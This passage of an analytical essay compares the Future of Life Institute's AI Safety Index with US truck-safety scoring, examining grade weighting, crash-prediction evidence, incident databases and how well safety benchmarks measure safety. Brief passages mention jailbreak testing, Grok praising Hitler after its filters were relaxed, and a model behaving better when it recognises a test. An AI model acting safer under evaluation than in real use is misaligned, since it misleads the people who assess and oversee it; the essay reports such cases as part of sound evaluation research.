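| Alibaba Cloud | xAI | Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks | 22% |
| xAI | DeepSeek | Current Harms | 14% |
| DeepSeek | Mistral | Nowhere | 0% |

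The pairs with 0% are cases of *dominance*, which means that one company does at least as well as the other on every component, so no reweighting of whole domains can put the other company ahead. People who accept the letter grades should therefore agree on the order of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, even if they disagree completely about what matters in AI safety.

Dominance can appear or disappear between editions. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), Google DeepMind had a C in Current Harms and OpenAI had a C−. A reader who cared mainly about current harms could have ranked DeepMind ahead then, but not after OpenAI received a C in the summer edition.

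Lower in the ranking, the order depends on the reader's priorities. A reader who worries only about catastrophes might average only Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety. On letter values, xAI then scores 0.57 and rises from seventh to fifth, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud tie at 0.23. A reader who gives Current Harms half the weight and divides the rest equally among the other domains would put xAI eighth, behind DeepSeek, and move Meta down to sixth.

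Current Harms has the most influence on this part of the list. Without it, xAI averages 0.54, ahead of Alibaba Cloud at 0.48 and Z.ai at 0.34. xAI stays behind both Chinese companies if any one of the other five domains is dropped instead. Its lower rank therefore depends on one domain, and largely on the reviewers' reaction to the sexual images that people made with Grok. That may be a good reason to rank xAI lower, but it is much narrower than the overall ranking suggests.

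The percentages are only a rough guide because they come from treating all weightings as equally likely, including some that hardly anyone would defend, such as 90% for Information Sharing. Weights closer to equal would reverse fewer pairs.

### What the letters leave out

These calculations use letter grades, which are less precise than the domain scores behind them, because the institute doesn't publish those scores. Averaging the letter values gives each of the nine companies a result lower than its published score. Anthropic gets 2.55 instead of 2.66, OpenAI 2.10 instead of 2.28, and Meta 1.05 instead of 1.32.

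The most likely reason is that the institute rounds down. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), xAI scored 1.23 and got a D, although its score was closer to a D+ (1.3). In the latest edition, xAI scored 0.65 and got an F, although it was just short of a D− (0.7). If the domain letters follow the same rule, a C+ can mean any score from 2.3 to just under 2.7, and an F any score below 0.7.

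This makes some of the dominance results stronger than others. Google DeepMind has a strictly better letter than Meta in all six domains. When letters are rounded down, a better letter always means a better score, so this result would hold even if the institute published unrounded scores. The same holds for each of the three leaders against each of the six companies below them.

Anthropic and OpenAI both have a C+ in Risk Assessment, but the institute says that OpenAI leads there because it tests for a broader range of risks and works with more varied outside testers. Anthropic therefore doesn't score at least as high as OpenAI in every domain. Since both Risk Assessment scores lie between 2.3 and 2.7, OpenAI's lead must be less than 0.4. Even a lead of 0.4 would put OpenAI first overall only if Risk Assessment had about 57% of the weight and the other domains shared the rest equally. Risk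 Assessment might need less weight if most of the rest went to Existential Safety, where both companies have a D+. For comparison, the OECD handbook says that no dimension should have more than half of the weight in Condorcet's type of ranking, because it would then decide the order by itself. Anthropic's first place is therefore robust to reasonable changes in the weights, though it isn't guaranteed.

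OpenAI and Google DeepMind received the same letter grade in three domains. The institute describes DeepMind as slightly behind in Risk Assessment, but DeepMind could be ahead by up to 0.3 in Current Harms, Information Sharing or both. A reader who cares mostly about those domains can't tell from the published grades which company should rank first.

Z.ai ranks above Alibaba Cloud by 0.01, even though Alibaba has a D− in governance where Z.ai has an F, and their other five letters are identical. This could happen if Z.ai scored 0.65 in governance and Alibaba 0.70, on either side of a grade boundary, while Z.ai scored slightly higher in another domain. On exact scores neither company is ahead in every domain, and a reader should treat them as tied.

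The unrounded scores could also reverse the result for xAI. Without Current Harms, xAI certainly overtakes both Chinese companies if the score behind its F in that domain was below about 0.25. For example, four Fs and one D would average 0.2. If the score was close to 0.7, xAI stays behind them.

### Losing a plus

Grade boundaries can also make small changes look large. OpenAI's overall score fell from 2.31 in the winter edition to 2.28 in the summer, which lowered its grade from C+ to C. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, and Alibaba Cloud's by almost four times as much, from 0.98 to 0.87, but both kept their grades because they didn't cross a boundary.

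One reviewer changing one grade could account for the whole fall of 0.03. If five reviewers grade each domain, one of them lowering a grade from a B to a C reduces the overall score by 1 ÷ (5 × 6) = 0.033. Two panel members had also left, one had joined, and Current Harms had two new indicators. Grades in individual domains changed more than the total did. OpenAI's letters improved in Current Harms and Existential Safety, got worse in Risk Assessment, governance and Information Sharing, and stayed the same in Safety Frameworks. The lower grades in three domains are probably more useful to OpenAI's managers and critics than the lost plus.

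Letter grades can also hide differences. Axios correctly reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each received a C, but OpenAI's score was 0.27 higher, nine times the drop that took it from a C+ to a C. Someone who saw only the letters would notice that drop, which is almost certainly noise, and miss the gap between the two companies, which may well be real.

Trucking has a harsher version of the same problem. In GAO's example of the one-truck company, a third violation would probably move the company directly from "insufficient information" to "prioritized for intervention". That violation could be as minor as unlawful parking, which had a severity weight of 1 out of 10. It would hardly make the company more dangerous, but it would give FMCSA enough data to count the first two violations as well.

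OpenAI lost a symbol and could regain it by improving its score by 0.02. The trucking company, however, may get a warning letter or an investigation, and a clean inspection wouldn't lower its measure. Both cases would look less dramatic if the publisher showed a range next to each score.

### An error that favours one company everywhere

Dominance protects a ranking from disputes about weights, but it offers no protection from an error that raises the same company's score in every domain. Suppose that reviewers overrate a company by an amount *e* in all six. Since the weights add up to 1, its overall score is too high by exactly *e* whatever the weights are:

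*w*₁(*x*₁ + *e*) + … + *w*₆(*x*₆ + *e*) = (*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₆*x*₆) + *e*

An analyst could try a million sets of weights and find the company in first place every time. The result would look robust even though every ranking contained the same error.

The Index's reliance on disclosure could produce such an error, because a company that writes unusually good documentation might gain a little in every domain. Suppose this made all of Anthropic's grades one step too high, so that its C+ in Risk Assessment should be a C and its B in governance a B−. Anthropic would then fall behind OpenAI in Risk Assessment and Existential Safety, and its average on letter values would be 2.22, only slightly above OpenAI's 2.10. If the grades were two steps too high, its average would be 1.90 and OpenAI would come first. There's no direct evidence of an error this large, but reweighting the domains can't rule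 it out.

According to the OECD handbook, testing for robustness is "certainly not" enough to guarantee a sensible composite, and a sound theory of what the score should measure is more important. For the AI companies, evidence that doesn't depend on disclosure would also help. The four model benchmarks provide some, because outsiders can run them without a company's cooperation. Neither Claude Opus 4.7 nor GPT-5.5 leads on all four. Claude does better on TrustLLM and the Center for AI Safety's tests, and GPT-5.5 does better on HELM Safety and AIR-Bench.

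## Whether truck-safety scores predict crashes

Crashes provide a test of truck-safety scores that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of weights. GAO and FMCSA both ran this test by scoring carriers on two years of records and counting their crashes over the next 18 months. They got similar results but drew nearly opposite conclusions. GAO emphasised that most of the carriers marked as high risk never crashed, while FMCSA emphasised that the group had more than twice the average crash rate.

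### Single violations

GAO first examined 754 individual regulations. For 593 of them, fewer than 1% of carriers had a violation, which GAO considered too few to analyse. It fitted 24 statistical models to the remaining roughly 160. The models predicted either whether a carrier would crash at all or its crash rate, and covered either carriers of every size or only those with more than 20 vehicles.

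Thirteen violations had a significant link with crashes in at least half of the 24 models. They included faulty headlamps, bad brake linings and missing records of drivers' hours. Only two, speeding and driving without a seat belt, had a substantial and stable link in all 24 models.

Even some of the 13 violations may have passed by chance. Under GAO's standard for significance, about one in ten violations unrelated to crashes would pass by chance in any one model, or 16 out of 160. The models used overlapping data, so passing in 12 of them is much weaker evidence than passing 12 separate tests.

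Most of the remaining rules, however, are broken too rarely to test, so GAO's results don't prove that they are irrelevant to safety. An earlier study for FMCSA pooled four years of data and still had fewer than ten inspections for about 70% of violations, so nobody can check most of the severity weights individually.

GAO also tried predicting crashes using only a carrier's size, its type of truck and whether it had crashed before. Given one carrier that later crashed and one that didn't, this model rated the first as riskier about 75% of the time. Adding violations improved the predictions a little, raising that figure to 77% for all carriers and from 78% to about 82% for those with more than 20 vehicles.

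### Why most high-risk carriers didn't crash

GAO then compared FMCSA's scoring method with its own stricter alternative, which required at least 20 inspections or 20 vehicles.

| | FMCSA's method | GAO's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers marked as high risk | 7,201 | 6,007 |
| Average vehicles per high-risk carrier | 21 | 46 |
| Share that later crashed | 39.0% | 67.1% |
| Total crashes | 12,624 | 22,961 |
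| Crashes per 100 vehicles | 8.38 | 8.25 |

The alternative looks much better if success means marking carriers that go on to crash. But the two groups had almost the same crash rate per vehicle, and a company with more trucks has more chances to crash. If crashes are independent, the chance that a carrier has at least one is:

chance of a crash = 1 − e^(−crashes per vehicle × number of vehicles)

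At a rate of 8.38 crashes per 100 vehicles, a carrier with one truck has an 8% chance of a crash in 18 months, and a carrier with 20 trucks has an 81% chance. At an ordinary rate of 3.4, a carrier with 20 trucks has a 49% chance. So a 20-truck carrier with an ordinary crash rate is about six times as likely to have a crash as a one-truck carrier with a very high rate.

About a quarter of FMCSA's high-risk carriers had one truck, and about 60% had five or fewer, according to GAO's breakdown by size. Of the high-risk carriers, 39% crashed. About 38% would have crashed if every vehicle in the group had been equally dangerous, at 8.38 crashes per 100 vehicles, and about 23% would have if they had been ordinary carriers of the same sizes.

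The 61% that didn't crash are therefore poor evidence that FMCSA chose the wrong carriers. The close match doesn't prove that the carriers were equally dangerous. Differences in risk between carriers would lower the expected share of carriers that crash, while a higher crash rate among the smallest carriers would raise it, and the two effects could cancel out.

Company size also explains much of the 67% figure for GAO's alternative. In the data GAO used for its models, about 66% of all carriers with more than 20 vehicles crashed. Some of the improvement may still be real, because the high-risk group's crash rate was 2.8 times that of the other scored carriers under the alternative, compared with 2.4 times under FMCSA's method. However, the two methods scored different sets of carriers.

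There is also a practical argument for investigating larger companies. GAO's high-risk carriers averaged 3.8 crashes each, while FMCSA's averaged 1.8. If every investigation costs the same and reduces crashes by the same proportion, investigating GAO's group would prevent about twice as many crashes per visit. But a company with 46 trucks probably takes more work to investigate than one with 21, and the owner-operators would still be on the road.

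### Categories that point the wrong way

The results for individual BASICs show how much the choice of outcome matters. This table gives GAO's results for carriers above and below the intervention thresholds under FMCSA's method.

| BASIC | Crashes per 100 vehicles, above threshold | Below threshold | Share that crashed, above threshold | Below threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe Driving | 7.1 | 3.6 | 38% | 59% |
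| Crash Indicator | 7.2 | 3.2 | 54% | 77% |
| Hours-of-Service Compliance | 6.6 | 3.6 | 29% | 43% |
| Vehicle Maintenance | 5.6 | 3.6 | 30% | 39% |
| Hazardous Materials | 5.5 | 3.5 | 61% | 77% |
| Controlled Substances/Alcohol | 3.2 | 5.2 | 10% | 55% |
| Driver Fitness | 2.9 | 3.9 | 50% | 70% |

In all seven BASICs, carriers above the threshold were less likely to have any crash, mostly because they were smaller. In Unsafe Driving, for example, they averaged about 20 vehicles, compared with 92 for carriers below the threshold. Carriers above the threshold had more crashes per vehicle in five BASICs and fewer in the other two, Controlled Substances/Alcohol and Driver Fitness.

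The drug and alcohol result is probably due to sparse data. Only 571 carriers were above that threshold, and together they had 133 crashes. Under GAO's stricter data standard, the relationship reversed, with 4.7 crashes per 100 vehicles above the threshold and 3.8 below. FMCSA plans to merge this category into Unsafe Driving because the data are so sparse.

Driver Fitness is harder to explain, because its relationship with crashes stayed negative under GAO's alternative. The National Academies panel suggested that the type of business matters. Among for-hire carriers that mainly run tractor-trailers or coaches, those with a Driver Fitness alert had 7.21 crashes per 100 vehicles, compared with an average of 5.20 for tractor-trailer and coach fleets generally. Carriers that make many short trips may collect paperwork violations but have few serious crashes, which would hide a positive relationship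 in the full data. Other for-hire carriers would be a fairer comparison, since for-hire work may itself be riskier.

### FMCSA's effectiveness test

FMCSA's main evidence comes from *The Carrier Safety Measurement System (CSMS) Effectiveness Test* (2014) by the Volpe Center, a research centre within the Department of Transportation. Volpe scored 278,318 carriers and found that those flagged in at least one BASIC later had 4.82 crashes per 100 vehicles, 79% higher than the rate of 2.69 for the rest.

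In a later update of the test, the difference was 61%. FMCSA reported that the high-risk group's crash rate was 178% above the national average, or nearly three times as high. The two percentages use different baselines, so comparing them directly would exaggerate how much more dangerous the high-risk group was than the other flagged carriers.

The Volpe Center also compared carriers of similar size, which deals with the problem in GAO's share of carriers that crashed.

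| Vehicles | Crashes per 100 vehicles, flagged | Not flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 7.64 | 3.23 | 137% |
| 6 to 15 | 6.64 | 2.67 | 149% |
| 16 to 50 | 5.96 | 2.74 | 117% |
| 51 to 500 | 4.90 | 2.67 | 84% |
| More than 500 | 3.72 | 2.32 | 60% |

This is probably the strongest evidence for the SMS. Flagged carriers had higher crash rates in every size class, and the difference was largest among the small carriers whose scores GAO trusted least. Crash rates also rose with the number of BASICs in which a carrier was flagged, from 4.26 for one to 5.77 for two and 7.17 for five or more.

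The result hardly changes without the Crash Indicator, which could be called circular because it uses past crashes to predict future ones. When FMCSA left it out, the flagged carriers still had 4.75 crashes per 100 vehicles.

A more serious problem is that the test counts crashes per vehicle, not per mile. A truck that is driven more has more chances both to crash and to collect the violations needed for a score. If flagged carriers' trucks drove 61% farther than other trucks, the 61% difference could disappear in a per-mile comparison. The National Academies panel thought the measure could be improved, but concluded that the SMS was identifying an appropriate group of carriers.

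FMCSA's warnings could have the opposite effect. The agency sent nearly 41,000 warning letters in fiscal year 2011, which overlapped with both GAO's and the Volpe Center's follow-up periods. If a dangerous carrier improved because of a letter, it would have had fewer crashes and its high score would have looked like a mistake. Both tests may therefore underestimate how dangerous the flagged carriers would have been without a warning.

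### Outside evaluations

GAO reviewed several outside studies and found that the relationship between scores and crashes was weaker when researchers analysed carriers individually rather than in groups. When a University of Michigan team evaluating the pilot programme analysed carriers individually, those above the Unsafe Driving or Vehicle Maintenance threshold had 1.1 to 1.8 times the crash rate of those below. The ratios in grouped data, from the same team and from FMCSA, went as high as 5.4. The team also found slightly lower crash rates above the thresholds for Driver Fitness and for cargo violations, and no clear difference for fatigue or for drugs and alcohol.

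The American Transportation Research Institute, the research arm of the American Trucking Associations, found that carriers above the threshold had crash rates 1.3 to 1.7 times those of carriers below it in four categories, including drugs and alcohol. Driver Fitness was again the exception, with a ratio of 0.87. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that in this study higher drug and alcohol scores were associated with lower risk. Both could be right, since the difference between carriers above and below a threshold can differ from the trend across all scores.

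Studies by Wells Fargo Securities and by James Gimpel of the University of Maryland were more critical. In most cases, the scores explained between nearly zero and 7% of the variation in individual carriers' crash rates (a measure known as R²). GAO concluded that the uncertainty around a prediction for one carrier was probably several times as large as the prediction. A trucking group that was suing FMCSA over the public use of its scores had commissioned Gimpel's study, but Wells Fargo reached a similar result.

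Crashes are so rare that even a score that measured risk perfectly would have a low R² for small carriers. If half of all one-truck carriers had a true rate of 2 crashes per 100 vehicles and the other half had a rate of 8, the variance in true risk would be 0.03² = 0.0009, while chance would add a variance of about 0.05. The perfect score's R² would therefore be 0.0009 ÷ (0.0009 + 0.05), or about 2%.

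Chance is a weaker explanation for a low R² among bigger carriers. With 25 trucks each, the variance from chance falls to 0.002 and a perfect score would reach an R² of 31%. Wells Fargo studied 4,600 carriers with at least 25 vehicles and 50 inspections each, so the low R² it found is a real weakness of the scores, unless large carriers differ much less in true risk than in this example.

Averaging can hide this weakness. FMCSA answered Wells Fargo by pointing to graphs of the average crash rate at each percentile, which showed a clear upward trend. Heavy Duty Trucking described a study by a critic named Iyoob, who objected that averaging hundreds of carriers removes most of the variation that a prediction should explain. For example, if a score explains 2% of the variation between individual carriers, averaging 400 carriers at each percentile divides the remaining 98% by 400. The score then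 explains 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.00245), or 89%, of the variation between the averages. The graph would show a strong trend even though the score was nearly useless for predicting one carrier's crashes.

### Prediction or prevention

FMCSA responds that these studies tested the wrong thing, because it never meant the scores to predict individual carriers' crash rates. It wants to find carriers whose violations resemble those of carriers that have crashed, and to intervene before they crash too. GAO disagreed. It wrote that FMCSA had named predicting individual carriers' crash risk as one purpose of the scores, and pointed out that the agency also published them as measures of each carrier's safety.

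*FMCSA Counters GAO Critique of Safety Program* (Patton, 2014) reported that Joe DeLorenzo, FMCSA's head of enforcement, accused GAO of assuming that carriers without crashes are not at risk. FMCSA later called that assumption "incorrect and irresponsible". The calculation for small carriers supports FMCSA on this point. But FMCSA was wrong to say that GAO's alternative focuses on carriers that have already crashed, because GAO counted crashes only after selecting its high-risk group.

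The National Academies panel accepted prevention as a sound goal and explained that a system designed for it can count a broken lamp, even if broken lamps cause few crashes, because a company that neglects its lamps may neglect its brakes too. A system designed only for prediction would instead rely heavily on past crashes and the few violations strongly linked to future ones. On this view, it matters less that GAO could link only two violations to crashes in every model.

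Warnings can still prevent many crashes only if carriers with many violations crash more than others. The Volpe Center's comparison by size supports this assumption for the SMS as a whole, but the Driver Fitness results suggest that it may not hold for every category. FMCSA's latest figures also support it for the whole system. Carriers flagged under the revised method, which has not yet taken effect, had 7.77 crashes per 100 vehicles, compared with a national average of 5.00.

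### Choosing between two carriers

Suppose a shipper is choosing between two carriers with ten trucks each. One is flagged and the other is not, and each has the average crash rate for its group in the Volpe Center's data. Over the next 18 months, the flagged carrier has a 40% chance of having more crashes than the other and a 13% chance of having fewer. There is a 47% chance that they tie, usually because neither has a crash.

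These odds are useful to FMCSA because it contacts thousands of carriers a year. They help the shipper less, because it makes only one choice and will probably never find out whether that choice was right.

The odds improve for large companies. If a flagged and an unflagged carrier each had 600 trucks and the average crash rate for their group, the flagged one would have more crashes about 90% of the time. The real odds are probably lower, since carriers within each group differ. A shipper comparing two flagged carriers, one at the 70th percentile and one at the 80th, has much less evidence to use, because the difference between flagged and unflagged carriers doesn't distinguish them.

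## Whether AI safety scores measure safety

GAO and FMCSA disagreed about truck scores, but both counted crashes. States report serious crashes whether or not the carrier wants them to, whereas AI companies rarely have to tell the public when their products hurt someone. Anyone testing an AI safety score must therefore choose something else to count. The candidates are reported incidents, reports of misuse, successful attacks by outside testers, broken commitments, and misbehaviour discovered after a model's release.

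### Reported incidents

Incidents are the closest equivalent to crashes, and most counts of them begin with news reports. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the AI Incident Database, whose editors review each submission by hand, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. An OECD monitor that uses software to search the news in many languages counted 435 in January 2026 alone, so the two apparently use different definitions of an incident. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined both sources with a third database and, after merging duplicates, had 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026. They found that companies report fewer than 2% of incidents.

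*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters that a harm must pass to enter an incident database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it. The report must then reach the database and be judged within its scope. Dramatic harms to vocal, English-speaking consumers are the most likely to get through.

Small differences at each filter multiply. Suppose an incident at a famous company has an 80% chance of passing each of the six filters, and an incident at an obscure company has a 60% chance. About 26% of the famous company's incidents would reach the database, but only 5% of the obscure company's. The famous company would appear to have more than five times as many incidents even if the true numbers were equal.

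Exposure is an even bigger problem. Carriers report their mileage, even if they do it badly, but the incident databases don't record how much people use each company's models, so a raw count favours companies with few users. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects failures of AI agents, says that none of its counts estimates how common failures are or how risky a vendor is. It counts a whole malware campaign as one record, as it does an event with a single victim. It also warns that vendors with mature disclosure programmes become more visible, so a company can look dangerous because it is open about its failures.

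*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) points to a method for calculating how far unreported cases could change a comparison. Suppose a database lists 40 incidents for one company and 20 for another, and captures between 5% and 50% of each company's incidents. The first company's true total could be from 80 to 800 and the second's from 40 to 400, so either company could have had more. The paper recommends getting exposure figures, including logs of near misses, from the organisations that use the systems.

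Regulators may eventually have better data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a draft of the EU's code of practice commits companies to reporting the chain of events and root causes behind a serious incident. These reports go to the authorities, so a European regulator might be able to repeat GAO's test on AI companies, but outside researchers would still depend on news reports.

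### Misuse, attacks, promises and late discoveries

Companies count misuse themselves. OpenAI, for example, regularly reports on malicious uses of its systems that it has disrupted, and the Future of Life Institute lists this reporting among OpenAI's strengths. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which used disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic in an index of AI incidents, warns that the numbers depend on how much each company invests in detection. If criminals have 1,000 accounts at each of two companies, and one finds half while the other finds a tenth, the more vigilant company will report five times as much misuse. The natural measure of exposure is the number of accounts or conversations, which outsiders usually can't check.

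When outside testers attack a model, it is much clearer how many chances the model had to fail, because the testers know how often they tried. MLCommons has run its AILuminate benchmark with and without jailbreaks. Stanford HAI reports that nearly every system scored lower under attack, some by a full grade or more. The benchmark was still a trial version and identified the models only by number, so nobody can use it to rank companies.

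The result of such a test depends heavily on the testers' effort. If each attempt has a 1% chance of breaking a model's safeguards, ten independent attempts will succeed at least once about 10% of the time, and 500 attempts will almost always succeed at least once. A fair comparison requires testers with the same skill, access and number of attempts for every model. Even then, the test measures only how well the safeguards resist attack, which is one of several factors that determine how much harm people suffer.

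Journalists, campaigners and the Index's own reviewers keep track of broken commitments. The more specific promises a company makes, the more it can break, so a company that promises nothing has a perfect record. According to the Future of Life Institute, the top four companies in the Index (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if they approach dangerous thresholds. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have no published safety framework to weaken. A simple count of weakened or dropped commitments would therefore rank the top four companies last.

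Users, researchers and developers all discover misbehaviour after a model's release. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler soon after an update that relaxed its safety filters, and screenshots spread within hours. Subtler faults can take much longer to find, so there has been more time to find them in older models. A company that studies its own models carefully will also find more faults to report. The Index's reviewers gave Alibaba credit for disclosing its model's tendencies to misbehave, but the same disclosure would count against the company in a tally of known faults.

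Of the five, attack tests with a fixed budget are probably the most practical for comparing models today. Serious incidents divided by usage would be a better measure of harm, but only if someone other than the companies could verify both numbers.

### Testing a developer's grade

Researchers could test the AI Safety Index with a study like GAO's, comparing one edition's grades with serious incidents per user in the following 18 months. They would have to exclude earlier incidents, because the Index now grades companies on these and the test would partly compare the grades with their own inputs. With nine companies, only a very strong relationship would be distinguishable from chance. The methodology the Future of Life Institute published with the latest edition doesn't mention any comparison of earlier grades with later harm.

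Cybersecurity research offers a partial precedent. Allmendinger and colleagues cite studies in which US companies' disclosures of cyber risks were associated with later breaches. The association weakened after the Securities and Exchange Commission issued guidance on such disclosures in 2011 and companies began to disclose cyber risks regardless of their exposure. Risk disclosures can therefore help predict harm, but they may become less predictive when all companies disclose the same things.

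### The safetywashing study

Even without an outcome to predict, researchers can check whether a benchmark measures something other than safety. In 2024 the most obvious candidate was general ability. A more capable model understands questions better, which could raise its score on a safety test even if its developer had done nothing to make it safer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happened.

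The researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, such as school mathematics and medical exam questions. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of these scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capabilities score. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between the capabilities scores and each safety benchmark, after reversing benchmarks where necessary so that higher always meant safer. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists have the same order and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

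For comparison, two ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. The researchers treated anything below 0.40 as low.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, when the text gives the answer | Social prejudice | 0.77 |
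| BBQ, when the text is ambiguous | Social prejudice | −0.37 |
| HarmBench with three kinds of jailbreak | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Machiavelli | Harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

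Tests of calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) show how this can happen. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

If a model is always equally confident, its Brier score is the squared gap between its confidence and its accuracy, plus its accuracy times its error rate. Lower scores are better, and only the first term measures calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident is perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time and always 85% confident is worse calibrated but scores better, at 0.01 + 0.0475 = 0.0575. In one study, the Brier score had a correlation of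 0.96 with accuracy on a general knowledge test, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20.

A safety benchmark can correlate highly with capability and still be useful. If more capable models really do repeat fewer falsehoods, a buyer has good reason to prefer them. The correlation is a bigger problem when the benchmark is used to grade how responsible a developer is, because the grade may reward the company for having more computing power. A low or negative correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good. WMDP scores fall as models improve because capable models know more dangerous facts, which is what the benchmark should detect.

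The study used older models, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, so its figures may not hold for current ones. But the idea has influenced later scorecards. Most of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, which probably explains how the center chose the tests for its dashboard.

### Whether safety benchmarks agree

Benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing should rank models similarly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They left out eight benchmarks that had formatting problems or too little variation.

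Benchmarks of the same ability mostly agreed, but those of the same safety concept often didn't. Many correlations were close to zero or negative among benchmarks of refusal, social bias and the detection of unsafe content. Some safety benchmarks also correlated more strongly with tests of ability than with each other.

The rankings from BBQ, a bias benchmark, resembled those of reasoning tests more than those of other bias tests. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. A model that answers "John" instead of saying that nobody can tell might be prejudiced, or it might reason badly. BBQ makes up a fifth of the HELM Safety composite, and Desai and colleagues found that it is often the only bias benchmark companies report when they release a commercial model.

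Whether two benchmarks ranked models alike depended more on how they were scored than on their subject. Pairs that both used a language model as the judge tended to agree, and after controlling for this, sharing a subject no longer predicted agreement. Four of HELM Safety's five tests use the same two judges, so any agreement among those tests may come partly from the judges.

Safety benchmarks may agree only weakly because they measure different parts of safety, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge. Doctors use the Apgar score to combine five signs of a newborn's health, and these needn't rise and fall together for the total to be useful. A composite safety score may be useful in the same way, but it depends on which measures someone chose to include. A buyer also can't assume that a model that scores well on one safety benchmark would do well on another.

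### Judges and ceilings

Khan and Hadfield-Menell show how much the scoring method alone can change a score. In their experiment, each model answered each prompt once, and all five scoring methods marked the same answers. On prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, that benchmark's own method marked 97% of the answers as unsafe. Another benchmark's method marked about 45% as unsafe, and a third, which looks for specific harmful details, marked only 12%.

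Changing the scoring method typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (median standard deviation of 0.155 versus 0.099). This held for only eight of the 13 models, so the researchers treat the result as suggestive.

A judge that is equally strict with every model doesn't change the ranking, but errors that vary by model can. Judges also respond to style. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite a study by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which adding an apology to the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. They also cite Zhu and colleagues, who found that judges overestimated the success of attacks three- to fourfold, depending on the model under attack.

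Agreement between benchmarks also depends on the type of harm. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.84 for fraud, but 0.39 for hate and violence, 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. People can agree fairly easily on whether an answer helps a fraudster, but they may disagree about whether an explanation of how companies collect personal data is harmful. Even the high figures may overstate agreement, because the 13 models included three that had been deliberately modified to remove their refusals, and almost any benchmark should find these less safe. In another study, which Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite, Gringras found almost no generalisation from one safety benchmark to another.

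Some benchmarks have also become so easy that they can't distinguish good models from one another. Stewart and colleagues found that three of HELM Safety's four refusal tests had average pass rates of 92% to 94%, compared with 67% on HarmBench. Stanford HAI reports that most models released in 2024 and 2025 have HELM Safety averages between 0.90 and 0.98, a range so narrow that the benchmark may not show meaningful differences.

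HarmBench therefore strongly affects the ranking, and a quarter of its prompts are requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues point out that success on these depends mostly on what the model memorised in training, not on whether it recognises a dangerous request. The copyright prompts make up 5% of the composite (a quarter of a fifth), so passing all of them rather than none would add 0.05, more than half the range that covers most recent models. Copyright matters, but few people would expect it to decide which of two models is safer.

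*Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) explains that these problems are worse for safety than for ability because whether an answer is harmful depends on the context and on people's values, whereas the answer to a mathematics question is right or wrong. Benchmark makers could at least report how uncertain their results are. But a review by Bean and colleagues, described in *EvalSafetyGap*, found that only 16% of 445 articles about benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

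### Harm outside the prompt

Even a benchmark with a perfect judge would miss many harms. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children by the kind of failure behind each. Misuse, poor governance and the setting in which people used the system were more common causes than defects in the model.

A weapon-detection system at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. This ordinary mistake became serious because nobody had to confirm it before the police responded. In another case, a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Jiao and colleagues argue that such a relationship can end in harm even if no single message is dangerous. A benchmark that judges each answer separately can't detect such harm, and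 *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* found that 68% of safety benchmarks use isolated, single-turn exchanges.

The exact proportions in the children's study are uncertain. The incidents come mainly from news reports, which may emphasise misuse because outsiders can see it more easily than a technical fault. The two coders also agreed only moderately on the type of failure, and the researchers call those findings provisional.

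Finally, a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use, so even a well-designed benchmark could overstate the model's safety.

### Processes and outcomes

Ratings of developers mostly avoid these problems by grading processes instead, such as whether a company has a safety framework, outside testers or protection for whistleblowers. The case for this is strong, because a company can control its precautions, while outcomes depend partly on luck. Processes also come before harm, so a poor grade can be a warning. When the possible harm is a catastrophe, raters can't wait for outcomes before adjusting the weights.

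FMCSA counts rule violations for similar reasons, but it could check its categories against crash data, which showed that carriers with worse Driver Fitness scores tended to have lower crash rates. Some of the 37 indicators in the AI Safety Index may be equally misleading, but nobody can identify them without outcome data.

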